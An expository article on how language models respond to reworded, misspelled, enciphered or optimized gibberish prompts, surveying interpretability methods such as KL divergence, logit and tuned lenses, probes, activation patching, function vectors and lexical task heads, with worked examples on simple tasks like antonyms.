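# How language models follow disguised instructions, and what interpretability can show about it

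## What a disguised instruction is, and how one checks that a model still follows it

A disguised instruction is a prompt that asks a language model to do the same task as a plain prompt, but whose wording, spelling, encoding or form hides the task from a reader. A language model is a program that continues text by computing how likely each possible next word is, picking one, and repeating. People usually direct these programs with ordinary sentences, but a model can often act on a prompt that makes no sense to a person. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) took a hundred ordinary requests and searched for garbled strings that would draw similar answers from a model called Vicuna. They found such strings for many of the requests.

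Researchers can measure how well a model handles such a prompt by counting its right answers. To find out whether it is doing the task the writer intended, they have to look at the computation inside the model, because a model can reach the same answer in more than one way.

### One instruction in five forms

Take the instruction "Give the opposite of the word: hot", to which the right answer is "cold".

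| Form | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Plain | Give the opposite of the word: hot |
| Reworded | Which word means the reverse of "hot"? |
| Scrambled | Gvie the oppstoie of the wrod: hot |
| ROT13 | Tvir gur bccbfvgr bs gur jbeq: ubg |
| Unreadable string | antonïm wieder /oppos} hotsche |

The reworded version is the mildest disguise. It removes only the key word "opposite", and any reader would still recognize the instruction. ROT13 is a simple cipher that replaces every letter with the one thirteen places further along the alphabet. The unreadable string is a made-up example, and nobody has shown that it works on any model. Melamed and colleagues give a real one, "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", which stands in for "Name two ways to aerate soil." It is not completely unreadable, since someone who knows the original can pick out "aerate soil", "ways" and perhaps "két", the Hungarian word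 for two.

### From tokens to output probabilities

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. The program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two kinds of component. Attention heads carry information from one token position to another, so the vector at "hot" can include information from "opposite" earlier in the sentence. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately.

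Neither component overwrites the vector. Each adds its result to what is already there, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out in their survey of the field. Leaving aside some rescaling steps:

vector after a layer = vector before it + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

The vector at one position after a given layer is called a hidden state, or activation. Each head and MLP adds its output to this vector, so the last hidden state equals the starting vector plus the sum of those outputs. Researchers can therefore remove or replace one contribution, leave the others as they were, and let the remaining layers run. The model multiplies the last hidden state by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

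In ROT13, "opposite" becomes "bccbfvgr", which a model will typically receive as several short fragments, none of them connected with opposites. The plain and enciphered prompts therefore enter the network as very different vectors. If the model treats them as the same request, its layers must form a shared task representation, which is internal information that encodes which task to perform, apart from the particular input and answer. Researchers have located some of what carries this information, including lexical task heads, which are attention heads whose output corresponds to words for the task, and function vectors, which are sums of head outputs that cause the model to perform a task when added to a hidden state.

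### Comparing the outputs

The simplest measure is performance retention, which is accuracy with the disguised prompt divided by accuracy with the plain prompt. If a model answers 80 of 100 antonym questions correctly when the instruction is plain and 60 when it is scrambled, retention is 0.6/0.8, or 75 per cent.

How large that loss is depends on the score expected from guessing. If the task offers two options ("Is the opposite of hot cold or wet?"), blind guessing scores 0.5. The plain prompt beats guessing by 0.3 and the scrambled prompt by 0.1, so only a third of the margin above chance is left. A model that guessed on every scrambled item would still show a retention of 62.5 per cent. With four options, the same accuracies leave 64 per cent of the margin. With free answers, a guess is almost never right, so the figure of 75 per cent can stand nearly as it is. Retention figures should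 therefore be reported with the chance level and the number of test items. On 100 two-choice items, a guesser's score has a standard deviation of about five percentage points, so 0.6 is only two standard deviations above chance.

Accuracy also discards most of what a model computes, since it registers only whether the chosen answer was right. Functional similarity uses the probabilities themselves. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between the output distributions P and Q that two prompts produce:

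KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

The sum runs over all possible outputs x, and the result is zero only if the distributions are identical. Suppose the plain prompt gives "cold" a probability of 0.9 and everything else together 0.1, while the scrambled prompt gives 0.8 and 0.2. Then

0.9 · ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.106 − 0.069 ≈ 0.037

The unit is the nat, which is used with natural logarithms. Swapping the two prompts gives about 0.044 instead, so anyone who reports a KL divergence has to state which prompt was the reference.

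A model's answer can change even when the divergence is small. If the probability of "cold" falls from 0.55 to 0.45 while that of another word rises from 0.45 to 0.55, the divergence is only 0.020, less than in the first example. Yet a model that always picks the most likely word would switch from the right answer to a wrong one.

Values for whole responses are much higher than those for a single word, because the logarithm of a response's probability is a sum over all its tokens. Melamed and colleagues estimate them by sampling responses to the original prompt, computing the log-probability of each response under both prompts, and averaging the difference. For the request about aerating soil, the garbled string's value was 3.7. If the logarithms are natural, the original prompt makes its own responses about 40 times more likely, on a geometric average, than the garbled string does. For comparison,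 the researchers showed the responses to OpenAI's GPT-4 and asked it for a prompt that could have produced them. The value for its suggestion, "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", was 19.4.

The English sentence therefore has a higher KL divergence from the original than the gibberish does. A plausible reason is that it drops the requirement of exactly two ways and adds a garden. KL divergence is affected by length, format and tone as well as by the task. In the same experiments, "Calculate 7 multiplied by 5." had a divergence of 4.7 from "Calculate 7 times 5.", although the task is the same. So a high divergence does not show that the model has stopped following the instruction.

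### Three claims that are easy to run together

Someone who reports that a model "still follows" a disguised instruction may be claiming any of these:

- Output match: the disguised prompt leads to the same answers as the plain one, or to nearly the same output distribution.
- Decodability: an observer can read the intended task out of the hidden states while the model processes the disguised prompt.
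- Causal use: the representation that the observer read out is what produces the answer, so that changing it changes the answer in the expected way.

A correct output does not show that the model used the disguised instruction to produce it, because several computations can produce "cold". The word is the opposite of "hot", but it is also one of the words that appear most often with "hot" in English text. A model that picked up only "hot" from a garbled prompt might therefore write "cold" by association. Words whose opposites are not their strongest associations make a better test. For example, the opposite of "deep" is "shallow", but "deep" suggests "sea". Even a perfect score on such words, however, does not show that the disguised prompt triggered the same internal process as the plain one.

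There is some evidence that prompts can produce similar outputs without being processed similarly inside the model. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) compared natural prompts with optimised ones, meaning strings that an automatic search had found to produce the same behaviour, and measured the KL divergence between them at every layer. In models trained to follow instructions, the pairs looked alike in the early layers, diverged in the middle ones and converged sharply in the last few. In base models, which have not had that training, the pairs tended to differ more from the start and also converged late. However, the measurement applies the model's final output step to each intermediate hidden state, and that step fits the late layers much better than the early ones, so part of the pattern may come from the method. In particular, the early resemblance could mean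 little more than that both readings were vague.

Decodability does not imply causal use either, because a hidden state can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, pointed out that early researchers largely assumed a model uses whatever an observer can extract from it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers, which process images, on a counting task. In the final layer, classifiers could read the count with high accuracy from the hidden states at the objects' positions, but exchanging those states no longer affected the model's answer. In the middle layers, exchanging hidden states flipped the answer, although the classifiers could recover little about the count. Language models may not behave the same way layer for layer, but these results rule out a general inference from decodability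 to causal use, or from causal use to decodability.

Matching outputs and a decodable task, even together, don't establish that the model uses the task representation to produce its answer. Suppose a model deciphers the ROT13 phrase, so that "antonym task" can be decoded from its hidden states, but no later layer uses the deciphered phrase, and the model produces "cold" simply because it associates the word with "hot". An observer who found matching outputs and a decodable task would wrongly conclude that the deciphered instruction led to the answer. Only an experiment that alters the task representation can reveal this mistake.

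### The basic tools

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) sorts the prominent ways of inspecting hidden states into three groups: projecting them onto the model's vocabulary, training classifiers on them, and intervening in the computation. It also presents an early activation verbaliser, a tool that describes hidden states in ordinary language.

The logit lens, one of the projection methods, applies the model's final output step to the hidden state of an earlier layer, as if the computation ended there. On the antonym prompt, it might produce "opposite" halfway through the layers and "cold" near the end. It needs no training, but an early layer may store information in a format that the output step cannot read. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for the models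 BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and adds a trained correction for each layer. Barez and colleagues warn that this correction can hide the intermediate steps, where one would expect to find a task, because it learns to imitate the model's final output. A newer variant, the Jacobian lens, uses the average effect that a small change in a hidden state has on the final layer. It works best in the intermediate layers, roughly 38 to 92 per cent of the way through Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Finding a task word with any of these lenses is evidence only that the task can be decoded from the hidden state, and finding none may mean that the lens is poorly suited to that layer.

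A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from hidden states, for instance whether the current task is antonyms, capitals or translation. The researcher has to name the categories in advance. If all the antonym items contain adjectives and all the capitals items contain countries, the probe can succeed by recognising the kind of word instead of the task. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) demonstrates this effect with synthetic text and hidden states that lacked the concept. The probe was about 50 per cent accurate, no better than guessing, when the concept was uncorrelated with the model's main task, and its accuracy rose with the correlation. Using the same input words for every task removes one such shortcut. Researchers can also train a second probe on random labels and measure how far the real one outperforms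 it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which interventions then have to confirm. For example, a researcher can erase the direction that the probe relies on and check whether the model's answers get worse. If they do not, the model may still hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a large set. Ideally each feature stands for one recognisable concept, so the autoencoder could find a feature for opposites without anyone looking for it. Barez and colleagues suggest checking how much of the hidden state the sum leaves out, whether a second training run finds the same features, and whether different annotators describe a feature in the same way. Even a stable,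 well-described feature may have no influence on the model's answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used an autoencoder to break down the information behind linear probes, and ranked the features separately by their weight in the probe and by how sensitive the model's output was to them. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped the output substantially more often than removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe, or the same number of random ones. Many of the features that made the probe accurate did little to drive the model's behaviour.

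Activation patching directly tests whether a model's activations causally affect its output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a version in which one stores activations from one run of the model, writes them over the corresponding activations in a run on a different input, and observes the effect on the output. When testing disguised instructions, the two prompts should ask about different words. Suppose one stores a hidden state while the model reads the ROT13 request for the opposite of "hot", and copies it into a run on "Give the French for the word: big". If the output changes from "grand" to "small", the copied state carried the antonym task in a form that the model can use. If it changes to "cold", the state carried the finished answer, and the result is not evidence of a task representation. If both prompts contained "hot", the output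 would be "cold" in either case, and one could not tell the two apart.

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) varied how they scored the output and corrupted the input in patching experiments, and found that these choices could lead to quite different conclusions about which components matter. Some related methods overwrite activations with zeros or random noise. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) cautions that this can push the model into states it would never reach on real text, and a wrong answer may then reflect general damage. Copying activations from a real run reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the copied activations are still combined with activations from a different run.

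A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's hidden states to push its output towards some property. To build one for antonyms, they can average the hidden states over many plain antonym prompts and subtract the average over translation prompts. If adding this vector makes the model answer a bare "hot" with "cold" and a bare "deep" with "shallow", the direction is sufficient to cause the behaviour. This does not show that the model relies on the direction when it handles the ROT13 prompt without steering. Barez and colleagues note that a direction which works may be only one of several internal representations of the same concept, and they advise testing a vector at different strengths and on paraphrases, and checking for side effects. A more direct test would take the direction from plain prompts and remove it while the model processes the disguised one. If the model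 stops producing antonyms but still performs other enciphered tasks, the two prompts share at least that part of their mechanism. If it still produces antonyms, it may be using another route or another copy of the same information.

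## The same task asked in different words or by examples

"The antonym of push is" and "Give me the antonym of the following word" ask for the same thing in different words. So does "narrow: wide; avoid: confront; revoke: grant; push:", which contains no instruction and leaves the model to infer the task from examples. These are very mild disguises, since a reader immediately recognises the task in all three, but the choice between such prompts can greatly affect a model's accuracy. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's eight-billion-parameter model, on one set of words with several instruction wordings and different numbers of examples. Its accuracy on antonyms, where guessing scores almost nothing, was about four times as high with the best prompt as with the worst.

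Some of that gap may have little to do with the task itself. A model can continue "The antonym of push is" with "a word that...", whereas three example pairs show that the answer should be a single word. Many words also have more than one antonym, so a scorer that accepts only one will mark some good answers wrong.

Among good instructions the differences can be much smaller. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) had a larger model write a few hundred instructions for each of 50 simple tasks and kept the five that worked best. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the version trained to follow instructions, averaged 89 per cent with the best instruction and 85 per cent over the top five. This selection leaves out the wordings on which the model did badly, so these averages don't show how badly it can do.

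### Function vectors from examples and from instructions

Todd and colleagues introduced function vectors in 2024 to isolate what a model learns from examples in its prompt. They took prompts with several question-and-answer pairs followed by a final question, and kept the ones the model answered correctly. For each attention head, they averaged the output at the last token over about 100 of these prompts. Because the prompts ask about different words, the average keeps what the prompts have in common and loses most of what is specific to any one answer.

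Next they shuffle the answers among the examples, so that "narrow" might stand beside "grant" and the pairs no longer define a task. They run the model on the shuffled prompt, replace the output of one head with its average from the intact prompts, and measure how much this helps:

score of a head = P(correct answer, with the head's output replaced) − P(correct answer, without the replacement)

A small set of heads scores well across many tasks. The researchers take the top 20 and, for each task, add up these heads' average outputs to get the task's function vector. When they add this vector to the hidden state about a third of the way through the layers, the model tends to perform the task even if the prompt contains only a bare word.

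An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so Davidson and colleagues made uninformative prompts by replacing the instruction with other text. They used random tokens to which the model assigns about the same probability as the real instruction, passages from Wikipedia, and instructions for other tasks. For example, the model might receive "Based in Toledo ," or "Provide the plural version" in place of "Create an opposing term". The researchers found similar heads with all three replacements and averaged the scores.

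In the best models, the resulting vectors raised accuracy on bare questions from below 20 per cent to above 50 per cent. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reaches 85 per cent with real instructions, so the vectors capture only part of what an instruction does.

The attention heads that mattered most for examples and for instructions were mostly different. The top 20 for each had only seven heads in common in the Llama models with three billion parameters, and four in those with eight billion. Four is still more than chance would produce, since two random lists of 20 from the larger model's 1,024 heads would share 0.4 heads on average. The effect of instructions also appears to be spread across more heads. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a top head for examples raised the probability of the right answer by about 1.5 percentage points on average, compared with about 0.7 for a top head for instructions.

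Davidson and colleagues then added both vectors at once, and in most models this worked better than adding either one alone. In some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the gain came from a stronger intervention rather than from different information in the two vectors.

In another experiment, the researchers selected heads using one kind of prompt and took their average outputs from the other. Accuracy fell in every case, but it usually fell less when they selected heads using instructions and recorded the outputs on examples. Heads that matter for instructions seem to play a minor part when the model learns from examples, and the heads that matter most for examples contribute less to following instructions. With two control sets, one of unrelated heads and one of the lowest-scoring heads, accuracy was at or below the baseline.

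The researchers conclude that the two ways of asking do not produce a common task representation through function vectors. They add that their method's failure to find a common representation does not prove that none exists.

### Heads that name the task

Yang and colleagues selected heads by what they output, not by how much they help. They applied the logit lens to each head's output and compared the top ten tokens with a list of words that describe the task. For antonyms, the list contains "opposite", "opposing", "reverse" and the Chinese character 反. A head counts as a lexical task head for a prompt if at least one of its top ten tokens is on the list. It counts as one for a style of prompt (instructions or examples) if this happens in at least 10 per cent of the prompts in that style.

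On several prompts, head 25 in layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (L16 H25) favours words for the kind of thing the answer should be. On "The capital city of Japan is", its top tokens are forms of "cities" and "towns". It also favours "cities" on "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:", which contains no word for a city that the head could have copied. When the task is to name the maker of a product, it favours "companies", and when the task is to name where a national park lies, it favours "countries".

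Instructions and examples shared an average of 73 per cent of a task's lexical task heads, counting only prompts that the model answered correctly. Tasks that call for similar kinds of knowledge also shared many heads, but unrelated tasks, such as translation, often used different ones.

Yang and colleagues used activation patching to test whether these heads affect the answer. They averaged the outputs of the lexical task heads over many prompts for the same task, which keeps what the prompts share ("capital city") and removes what varies between them ("Tokyo"). They then copied the averages into a run on a prompt containing only "Japan:", and multiplied them by larger and larger factors. Accuracy rose in much the same way whether the averages came from examples or from any of five instruction wordings.

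As a control, the researchers patched the same heads with average activations from a related task, using prompts such as "The currency used in Japan is". This did not produce the same gain in capitals, so the effect depends on what the heads output and not only on how active they are. Patching recovered between 10 and 90 per cent of performance, depending on the task.

The method also had some success beyond single-word questions. On two-step tasks, such as naming the capital of the country in which a park lies, patching the heads for both steps recovered 12 to 50 per cent. In another test, the researchers amplified the heads that output "Python" while the model completed JavaScript functions. With moderate amplification, the model switched to Python in 90 per cent of cases. One published completion contains a correct Python loop written as comments inside the JavaScript function. With stronger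 amplification, the model only repeated the word "Python".

### How both results can hold

The figures of four heads in 20 and 73 per cent describe different groups of heads, so they don't conflict. Yang and colleagues, including Todd and David Bau from the original work on function vectors, compared their lexical task heads with the top 20 function vector heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found little overlap.

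This is unsurprising given how the two teams selected heads. Davidson and colleagues averaged each head's score over all tasks, so a head that helped only with capitals would score badly. Yang and colleagues instead made a separate list for each task, with no limit on its length. Davidson and colleagues also scored heads by replacing them one at a time, at normal strength, which could miss heads that have an effect only in combination. Yang and colleagues patched whole groups of heads and amplified them.

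A model can therefore have one set of heads that names the task in both styles of prompt and other sets that depend more on the style. Davidson and colleagues warn that representations that depend on the prompt's form will be hard to monitor when someone obscures the task. Monitoring the lexical task heads might avoid this problem, but both studies used readable prompts.

The 10 to 90 per cent calls for some caution because the signal was amplified. A factor above one makes the signal stronger than these heads normally supply, so the result shows what the heads can do but not how much they normally contribute. The experiments also add a task signal where there was none. Like steering, they therefore do not show that a model depends on that signal in a prompt that works.

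The word lists are another weak point because someone has to decide which words describe a task, and some of the choices are generous: "game" counts for naming an athlete's sport, "device" for naming a musician's instrument and "institution" for naming the producer of a product. Longer lists give an irrelevant head more chances to match, and a head needs only one match in ten tokens on one prompt in ten to qualify. Yang and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Grok 4.2 Beta write lists, and these picked out comparable heads, so the result probably doesn't depend on the researchers' choice of words.

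However, these words do not show for certain what a head represents. For translation into French, the list contains only names for the language, such as "French" and "français". A head that outputs "French" may represent the translation task, or it may just make French words more likely. Other tasks have no obvious name. When the model had to pick the even number from a short list, heads favoured "pair", "two" and "duo", which are related to even numbers but do not state the rule. The logit lens would also miss any head that encodes a task in a form unlike the vocabulary.

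Sparse autoencoders can find features without word lists. For prompts made of examples, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) found one group of features that detects the task and another that carries it out. Yang and colleagues compare this division to their own. *SAIF* (2025) applied the technique to instructions, identifying features related in meaning to the instruction and using them to steer the model's output towards following it. Features found this way need not correspond to particular heads, so they may capture parts of a task representation that a search through heads would miss. But a person or a model still has to interpret each feature, and one that responds to the word "translate" may not be involved in translating.

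### Where in the prompt the task representation forms

All these methods depend on where in the prompt the researcher looks. Function vectors and lexical task heads both use the last token before the answer. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) examined whether other positions would also work. They used Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, and repeated the main tests on Qwen3 models. The prompts consisted of examples in a fixed format, with "Q:" before each question and "A:" before each answer.

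Their main tool was the task vector, which Hendel and colleagues introduced in 2023. It is simpler than a function vector. The researcher copies the whole hidden state at one token in one prompt and writes it over the corresponding hidden state in a second prompt, which has no examples. The first prompt ends in an unrelated question, so the copied state should not contain the answer to the second prompt's question.

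Copying the hidden state at the final colon, just before the answer, into another prompt could transfer the task. This worked better with more examples in the source prompt on 12 of 14 simple tasks. The same procedure at the "Q", the colon after it, the "A" and the preceding line break restored almost no accuracy on most tasks, however many examples came before. Yet a linear probe at those same tokens could identify which of the 14 tasks was under way almost without error. The probe remained accurate on a subset of tasks with a shared vocabulary, so differences in wording between tasks don't fully explain its success.

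The task was thus decodable at many tokens where patching had little causal effect. Li and colleagues call the transferable representation "just-in-time" because the model forms it where an answer is about to begin. But when they copied the hidden state from the colon after "Q" onto the final colon, they partly restored the task. Some usable information must therefore be present earlier, and where it is inserted affects the result.

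On two tasks, counting the colours or the fruits in a list of three words, the task vector recovered less than half the accuracy that the model achieved with 32 examples. The researchers suggest that counting requires the model to keep track of intermediate results, which it may not condense into one vector. When a prompt required several different tasks in a row, the vector at the colon represented only the first task. Representations of the later tasks formed at the commas between the answers.

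If a patching experiment fails on a disguised instruction, it may therefore mean only that the researcher chose the wrong token, or that the model spreads the task over several tokens. These results come from examples in a regular format, and an instruction may produce a different pattern, particularly if the prompt does not clearly mark where the answer should start.

### Why equivalent prompts lead to different answers

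Yang and colleagues propose that some prompts fail because the heads that name the task, which both instructions and examples can activate, are not active enough. Prompts that the model answered correctly activated more of these lexical task heads, and activated them more strongly, than prompts it answered wrongly. When the researchers added more examples, accuracy rose together with the number or output strength of these heads on 14 of the 17 tasks.

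To test whether the weak activation was a cause of the failures, the researchers took failed prompts and replaced the outputs of the lexical task heads with scaled-up averages from successful prompts. This fixed some of them. But because only failed prompts were chosen, accuracy started at zero, and any disturbance that changed answers could only have raised it. Stronger evidence comes from heads later in the model, which the researchers call retrieval heads. These output the answer itself, such as "Tokyo", rather than the task. As the lexical signal grew, more retrieval heads produced the right answer, and each contributed more to that answer's score. The task heads seem to select among the many things that the model associates with Japan.

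When the selection is too weak, the model can answer with a different association. Asked who produced the Bluesmobile, a car from the film "The Blues Brothers", it sometimes named the film instead of the maker, Dodge. Examples can also fit a second task. In "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", North Korea is both the missile's producer and its country, and the model answered "America". Ambiguous examples like this weakened the heads for producers and strengthened those for countries.

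The effect was stronger with numbers. Given [2, 5] → 2 and [3, 4] → 4, the model chose the even number from new lists with 94 per cent accuracy. When the second example was changed to [4, 3] → 4, its accuracy fell to 0 per cent. But both examples then also fit "choose the first number", so the model had followed a reasonable reading of the prompt. One should check that the prompt still determines the task before counting a wrong answer as a failure to understand a disguised instruction.

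Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, explain the differences without identifying any particular heads. They treat the model as a smooth function of its hidden state h. If two prompts with the same meaning produce the states h₀ and h₁, then for small differences

ln P(answer | h₁) − ln P(answer | h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

Here g is the gradient, which points in the direction in which a small change to h₀ would raise the answer's log-probability fastest. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the size of the right-hand side is at most the length of g times the distance between the two states. If either factor is close to zero, the two prompts must give the answer nearly the same probability.

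In Llama-3.2-3B, the gradient was largest in the early layers and smaller later, but the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost zero to about 70, and the upper bound grew too. ResNet, an image classifier, instead drew images of the same class closer together through much of the network. Liu and Chu argue that language models are sensitive to wording because they spread equivalent prompts apart instead of clustering them.

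The distances for images and language models are less directly comparable than they look, because the image vectors were scaled to the same length before measuring, whereas the language-model distances are raw differences. Each layer adds to the hidden state, so a language model's vectors can grow longer with depth, and the distance between them can grow too, even if the angle stays the same. The approximation is also doubtful at a distance of 70, because it holds only for small changes.

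A high upper bound also doesn't mean that the output will change. Suppose the gradient is (0.1, 0) and the difference between the states is (0, 70). The bound is 7, enough to make an answer about 1,100 times more or less likely, but the predicted change is zero because the two vectors are perpendicular. Other evidence from Liu and Chu supports some link between the bound and behaviour. Within a family of models, those with higher average bounds also scored as more sensitive on an existing measure. When they forced the two hidden states to be equal at one layer, sensitivity fell, though some reduction is inevitable when the later layers start from the same vector.

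A model's internal states can differ even when its output is the same. Li and colleagues found that the task vectors for finding one antonym were distinct from those for finding an antonym as the first of several tasks, although both supported the same answers. A large distance between hidden states is therefore poor evidence that two prompts trigger different tasks, since it may reflect style, format or what comes later in the prompt.

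The output can hide differences of another kind, which appear if one splits its score into interactions among the input variables, here the words of the prompt. The interaction of two words is the effect of having both, beyond the sum of their separate effects:

I(a, b) = v(a, b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(neither)

where v is the score of the answer when only the listed words are present and a neutral filler replaces the others. Interactions among three or more words follow the same principle, and all the effects together add up to the full score. Suppose that in "The opposite of hot is", the word "hot" alone adds 2 to the score of "cold" and its interaction with "opposite" adds 3. In "In weather, the reverse of hot is", "hot" again adds 2, but its interaction with "reverse" adds only 1 and its interaction with "weather" adds 2. Both scores rise by 5. In the second prompt, however, most of the rise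 comes from association, and the answer may fail on a word whose opposite is not so closely tied to the weather. The figures are invented, but they show how a stable answer can rest on a less stable combination of influences.

Liu and Chu also measured which changes to a prompt move the hidden states furthest. Using Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, they compared typing errors, small formatting errors such as a missing space or a stray capital, and paraphrases in which a language model replaced one to three words with equivalents. In Qwen1.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, paraphrases shifted the hidden states least and typing errors shifted them most. They attribute this to tokenisation, since a typing error can break a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces, while a paraphrase leaves most of the tokens unchanged.

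## Misspelled, scrambled and unusually split words

Scrambled words are harder for a model to recognise than for a person because a program called the tokenizer cuts text into tokens before the model receives it. Someone who reads "relatinioshp" sees the twelve letters of "relationship", with the first six and the last in place, and usually recognises the word. The model receives tokens instead of letters, and none of them is the token for "relationship".

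### How a tokenizer cuts a scrambled word

Most current models use byte-pair encoding, or BPE. To build a vocabulary, the algorithm starts from single bytes (one per letter in English), joins the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a large body of text, and repeats. It then splits new text into tokens by applying the same joins in the same order. A word therefore always produces the same tokens. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls this the word's canonical tokenization.

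Llama 3's tokenizer joins adjacent pieces of text into longer ones until "relationship" becomes a single token. Scrambling the word separates letters that the tokenizer would otherwise join, so the joining stops earlier and leaves shorter tokens.

| Text | Possible tokens |
|---|---|
| relationship | relationship |
| relatinioshp | rel, atin, ios, hp |
| relationship, cut unusually | relation, ship |

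The split in the second row is only an illustration, because the pieces depend on the tokenizer. The model's learned vector for "ios" probably reflects Apple's phones more than relationships, and the model has to work out the original word from several such vectors. The third row is a non-canonical tokenization. A reader would notice nothing because the letters are unchanged, but the model was rarely or never trained on this sequence of tokens for the word.

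Scrambling the inner letters of words destroys little information. Some pairs, such as "form" and "from", can't be told apart without the order of their inner letters, but *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) concludes that the overall loss is probably limited. The model's difficulty comes from the form in which it receives the information.

### Scoring the reconstruction of a word

Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Word Form Matters*, tested how well Llama models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters reconstruct scrambled words. They took sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and chose words of at least ten letters that the tokenizer keeps whole. They then varied two quantities:

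scramble ratio = scrambled letters / letters available for scrambling

context integrity = context words kept / words in the original sentence

The first and last letters always stay in place. "Relationship" has ten inner letters, and "relatinioshp" rearranges five of them ("onshi" becomes "niosh"), so its scramble ratio is 0.5. To reduce the context, the researchers replaced other words with underscores. The scramble ratio and the amount of context each took five values from 0 to 1, giving 25 combinations.

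The semantic reconstruction score compares two hidden states from the same layer, one at the intact word's token and one at the last piece of the scrambled word:

score = (x_intact · x_scrambled) / (‖x_intact‖ ‖x_scrambled‖)

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. The researchers used the last piece of the word because information in these models flows only from earlier positions to later ones, so the earlier pieces cannot reflect the whole word.

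At the lowest layer the two vectors were unrelated, even with mild scrambling. The score then rose through the layers, ending close to 1 at a scramble ratio of 0.25 but only at about 0.5 when the researchers scrambled all the inner letters. Context made little difference. At a ratio of 0.25, the curves for different amounts of context were nearly identical, with a slight drop when no context remained. In the 3B model they were also nearly identical at a ratio of 1, where context might be expected to matter most.

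In the two smaller models the score kept rising with depth, but in the 70B model it rose and then fell in the later layers for heavily scrambled words. Wei and colleagues suggest that larger models reinterpret these words as unrelated ones. The late layers may instead switch from processing the current word to predicting the next one, which would lower the score even though the model had recovered the word earlier. But that would not explain why the smaller models show no such decline.

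To check that the score reflects behaviour, the researchers compared different scramble levels of the same word. When the levels were far apart, the version with the lower score almost always had the higher KL divergence from the intact prompt. But heavier scrambling both lowers the score and changes the output, so the two would move together even if they were otherwise unrelated. Busigin and Pinter (2026) provide better evidence in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, where they used a similar score in Llama 2-7B on correctly spelled words that they had cut into pieces. The model's top prediction for the next token matched its prediction after the intact word 78 per cent of the time for the fifth of words with the highest scores, compared with 24 per cent for the lowest fifth.

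### Whether context helps

The score cannot capture every effect context might have, because it is computed at the position of the scrambled word. In "its good relatinioshp with the dictator", the hidden state at "relatinioshp" contains nothing about "dictator", which comes later, so masking the words to the right cannot change the score. Removing the whole context also removes the words to the left, so Wei and colleagues have shown that those words contribute little at that position. But at the position where the model begins its answer, it can use the full sentence, and it may work out the word there.

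In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) give context a larger role. They asked models to name a word from its definition, such as "cygnet" from "a young swan", and inserted stray characters into important words in the definition. "Young" is one token, but "youneg" is split into "you" and "neg". They also tested the correct spelling split into two tokens, "y" and "oung", to separate the effect of the wrong letter from the effect of the split. They then looked for typo neurons, which are MLP units that were more active on the misspelling than on either correct version.

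In Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, many of these neurons were in the middle layers, which earlier research associates with wider context. This evidence is indirect because it relies on what those layers generally do. The neurons are also not specific to typing errors. When Tsuji and colleagues switched off the top 0.5 per cent of neurons in the smallest Gemma 2 model, accuracy fell from 100 to 84 per cent on correctly spelled definitions and from 86 to 73 per cent on misspelled ones.

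### How a model joins the pieces

Wei and colleagues also measured the total attention from the last piece of a word to all of the word's pieces. This attention rose with the scramble ratio in every layer, and much of it came from particular heads. In the 1B model these were heads 2 and 3 in the lowest layer, 12 and 26 in the middle layers, and 14, 24 and 25 in the last. Because these heads stood out at every level of scrambling, the researchers describe them as specialised in word form. But the measure adds up attention over all the pieces, so it can rise simply because a scrambled word has more pieces. The researchers also did not intervene on the heads, so their results don't show whether the reconstruction depends on them.

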